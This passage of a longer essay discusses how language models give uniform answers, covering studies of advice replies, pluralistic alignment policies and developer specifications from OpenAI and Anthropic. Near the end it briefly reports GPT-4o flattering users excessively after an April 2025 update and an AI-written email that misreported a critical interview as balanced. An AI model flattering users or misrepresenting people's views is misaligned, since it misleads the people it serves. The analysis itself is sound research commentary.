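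A language model labeled 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The variety in the human replies was equivalent to 3.87 equally common kinds, compared with between 1.01 and 1.45 for each model. Using other judges changed the size of this gap but not its direction.

These figures show that the models comfort nearly everyone, whether the person has lost a parent or is about to cheat a flatmate. They compare replies to different situations, so they don't measure how much a model's advice varies when one person repeats a question.

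Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the human replies were a flawed standard. Reddit users had voted for them, and voters can reward a cruel reply because it is entertaining. When the researchers trained a small Olmo 3 model to imitate the human replies, its replies became as varied as people's but gave worse advice. Where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomers. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation above the original model's reply only about a quarter of the time, whether they were judging what the person would want now or what would help later.

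Another method worked better. The model wrote several replies, some of them guided by reasoning that the researchers had reconstructed from the human reply. Training then favored the reply whose approach was most similar to the human one, and a final stage rewarded quality. The resulting model pushed back in 51% of the cases where a judge thought it should. In a second study, 159 raters preferred it to the original model 56.3% of the time when judging longer-term help, but only 49.5% of the time when judging what the person would want now. If raters choose the reply they would like to receive now, preference training will not reward this model's advantage in longer-term help.

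The raters also saw slightly more potential for harm in the new model's advice, although the model judges had predicted less. The raters were also guessing how the advice would turn out for other people, and nobody followed it to see whether it worked.

The original model seems to have had information it didn't use. A simple classifier, given the model's internal state just before it replied, identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but only 5% of the model's replies to those situations were constructive challenges.

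People who get similar advice from models may not become more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people wrote advice about dilemmas before and after talking with a chatbot. Afterward, their advice echoed their own chatbot's wording, and each text kept more closely to one theme. But the researchers detected no convergence among people who had used the same company's model. They could have missed a small effect. The dilemma strongly shaped what people wrote, and the chatbot's influence was specific to each conversation.

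### What a single answer gains and loses

The best argument for giving one answer is that it is usually better than the varied alternatives. Model judges preferred the narrower stories of fully trained Olmo 3 models, and people preferred the original Olmo 3's advice to the more varied imitations. For most requests, the person asking has no reason to accept a worse reply just so that someone else gets a different one.

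Searching for something new, such as a drug, is an exception because it matters most that somebody finds one, whereas for a dinner recipe the average result matters most. Suppose 100 chemists each test a different idea, and each idea has an independent 5% chance of working. On average five ideas work, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. If an assistant instead gives all the chemists the same better idea, with a 10% chance of working, the average number of successes doubles to ten, but 90% of the time nobody succeeds. About 50 different ideas, each with a 10% chance, would restore the original chance of at least one success.

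But someone has to pay to test the 95 ideas that fail, so variety is expensive when each test costs a lot. Models also needn't offer variety by default, since a chemist can ask for a list.

Consistency matters where people have a claim to the same treatment. If two tenants in the same position ask whether a landlord may keep their deposit, they should get the same answer. People in different positions can still get different advice. Giving everyone who asks the same answer can also treat other people unequally. If an assistant recommends the same plumber to everyone in a town, the other plumbers get no recommendations.

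One answer is also quicker to read. Someone who wants dinner in half an hour doesn't need five menus. But a short reply can still name one or two other good options in a sentence.

Variety also protects against shared mistakes. If an assistant sends 1,000 small firms to one supplier with a 2% chance of failing each year, an average of 20 firms a year will lose their supplier, the same as if it spread them evenly over 50 suppliers with the same risk. But with one supplier, all 1,000 firms lose it at once, about every 50 years. A developer could reply that a shared fault is easier to find and correct for everyone. That is true of a bad recipe, but it helps less when the fault appears only after 1,000 firms have run out of parts.

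Rios-Sialer adds that a model that suppresses rare outputs loses the cases that carry the most information, have the highest stakes and involve the least represented people. One objection is that most rare strings of text are rare because they are bad. Rios-Sialer partly answers this by arguing that diversity has no meaning until the people concerned specify which differences matter. Those might be the characters' jobs and families in a story, while for a political question they are the views people hold. A minority gains little if an assistant states the minority's view in only one of every twenty conversations.

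### Three policies for contested questions

The 2024 paper *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, proposes three ways for a model to handle disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular view when someone asks for it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each view as often as a chosen population does.

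If 55% of a country's people oppose compulsory voting, 35% support it and 10% are undecided, a model's answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" depends on its policy. Under the Overton policy, everyone reads that compulsory voting raises turnout, especially among poorer people, and that opponents consider abstaining a right. Under the steerable policy, a debater who asks for the best case in favor gets only that case, and an opponent who asks for the case against gets an equally good one. Under the distributional policy, if the model draws each answer at random in these proportions, about 55 of every 100 people read "no", about 35 read "yes" and about 10 read that the matter is undecided.

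The hundred answers match opinion in the country, but a single reader can't tell that from one answer. That reader gets a view chosen at random, regardless of the evidence, the reader's values or the question. Anyone who asks twice has a 56.5% chance of getting a different position the second time (1 − 0.55² − 0.35² − 0.10²). Sampling suits a simulated survey, where someone will count all the answers. For a single reader, stating the percentages and explaining the reasons behind them is better.

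Every version of the distributional policy also requires someone to choose which population to match. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, polls have long found majority support for it, so an assistant matched to Australians would usually give the opposite answer. The Overton policy requires someone to decide which views are reasonable and how much space each deserves. If 95% of specialists agree, giving the other 5% equal space misleads the reader. The steerable policy leaves the choice to the user, which works only if the user knows which view to ask for.

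Later tests suggest that models do better at some of these policies than at others. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested the Overton policy in 2025 by having 1,209 Americans judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean an answer covered every viewpoint. Some people may have marked an answer down because it put their view beside others they reject, so even an answer that surveys opinion very well might not score 1.

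In November 2025, Anthropic published a test relevant to the steerable policy. It used pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as two essays on the same law, and measured how often a model helped both sides equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and graded the answers with one of its own models, so small differences mean little, but the high scores suggest that widely used assistants can argue either side. Dierking and colleagues showed that one-sided training can destroy this ability. They accept a narrow default as long as the model adapts it to context. For example, an assistant may suggest recipes with meat until it learns that the user is vegan.

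Sorensen and colleagues found that base models tended to match the distribution of human survey answers better than the assistants made from those models. Asking a model to state the distribution usually gives a closer match than asking it the question repeatedly and pooling its answers.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is about the closest thing a chat assistant has to an atlas maker's preface. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the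 model shouldn't adopt one based only on a guess about what they want to hear.

This combines a default meant for everyone with the steerable policy on request. It requires the request to be explicit, whereas Dierking and colleagues would also let the model infer a suitable perspective from the conversation. Each position makes sense for some subjects. A user who has mentioned being vegan will welcome a lentil recipe, but a user who has mentioned voting for a party may still want an impartial account of its tax plan.

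OpenAI also wants models to help people reflect without deciding for them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The revised spec drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style follow each person's preferences. Answers could then vary more between users, unless most users prefer the same familiar style.

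A short answer can include both the typical case and the range of possibilities, as an example in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* shows. A user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marks the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. In its preferred answer, the assistant first says that dizziness has many possible causes, then names orthostatic hypotension, a drop in blood pressure, as the typical one in such cases and explains when to see a doctor.

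The word "objective" is harder to put into practice. The journalist Vauhini Vara examined it in *The Atlantic* in December 2025, drawing on Daston and Galison's history. MPIWG's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* (2025) notes that she quoted their comparison of objectivity to "some improvised contraption soldered together out of mismatched parts". Those parts can conflict. An objective answer about compulsory voting might add no judgment to the sources, as Christeller left the torn edges on his specimens, or it might use expert judgment to decide which sources deserve weight. An assistant can't be objective in Christeller's sense because companies adjust it throughout training, and an instruction to be objective doesn't settle which judgments the assistant should make.

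Vara also found a conflict within the document. Briefly's *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism*, an excerpt from the article, contrasts the rule to "assume an objective point of view" with a line OpenAI added in September 2025, which described an assistant inspired by the way technology has "consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". Whether technology has consistently done this is contested, and the line assumes that it has, though OpenAI could answer that an optimistic character can still report harms accurately. Vara's example was an AI-written email in which a relative praised her for balancing the benefits of AI in an interview that had been critical. One email can't show that the added line was responsible, but it does show how a pleasant default can lead a model to misreport a particular person's view.

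Models also don't always follow their published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the revised specification.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character than on rules, as Mowshowitz points out. Its defaults on contested questions are similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. It wants Claude to give balanced information, to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself unless there is good reason to share them, and to be able to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even if that is unwelcome.

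The constitution also addresses scale more directly, warning Claude against flattening the world's diversity and asking it to consider the effects of talking with so many people at once. On creative work, it mostly weighs the value of the writing, such as a realistic crime scene, against the risk that someone will misuse the details. This helps Claude decide whether to help with a story, but not whether to use the same hero, such as a lighthouse keeper, every time.

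Anthropic suggests an exercise that would fit the second problem. When a request could be harmful, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. For a question about household chemicals, the best policy may well be one careful answer. For 200 students who need a plot about loneliness, the same exercise would favor 200 different plots, but Claude would have to produce them in separate conversations, without knowing which plots it had given the other students.
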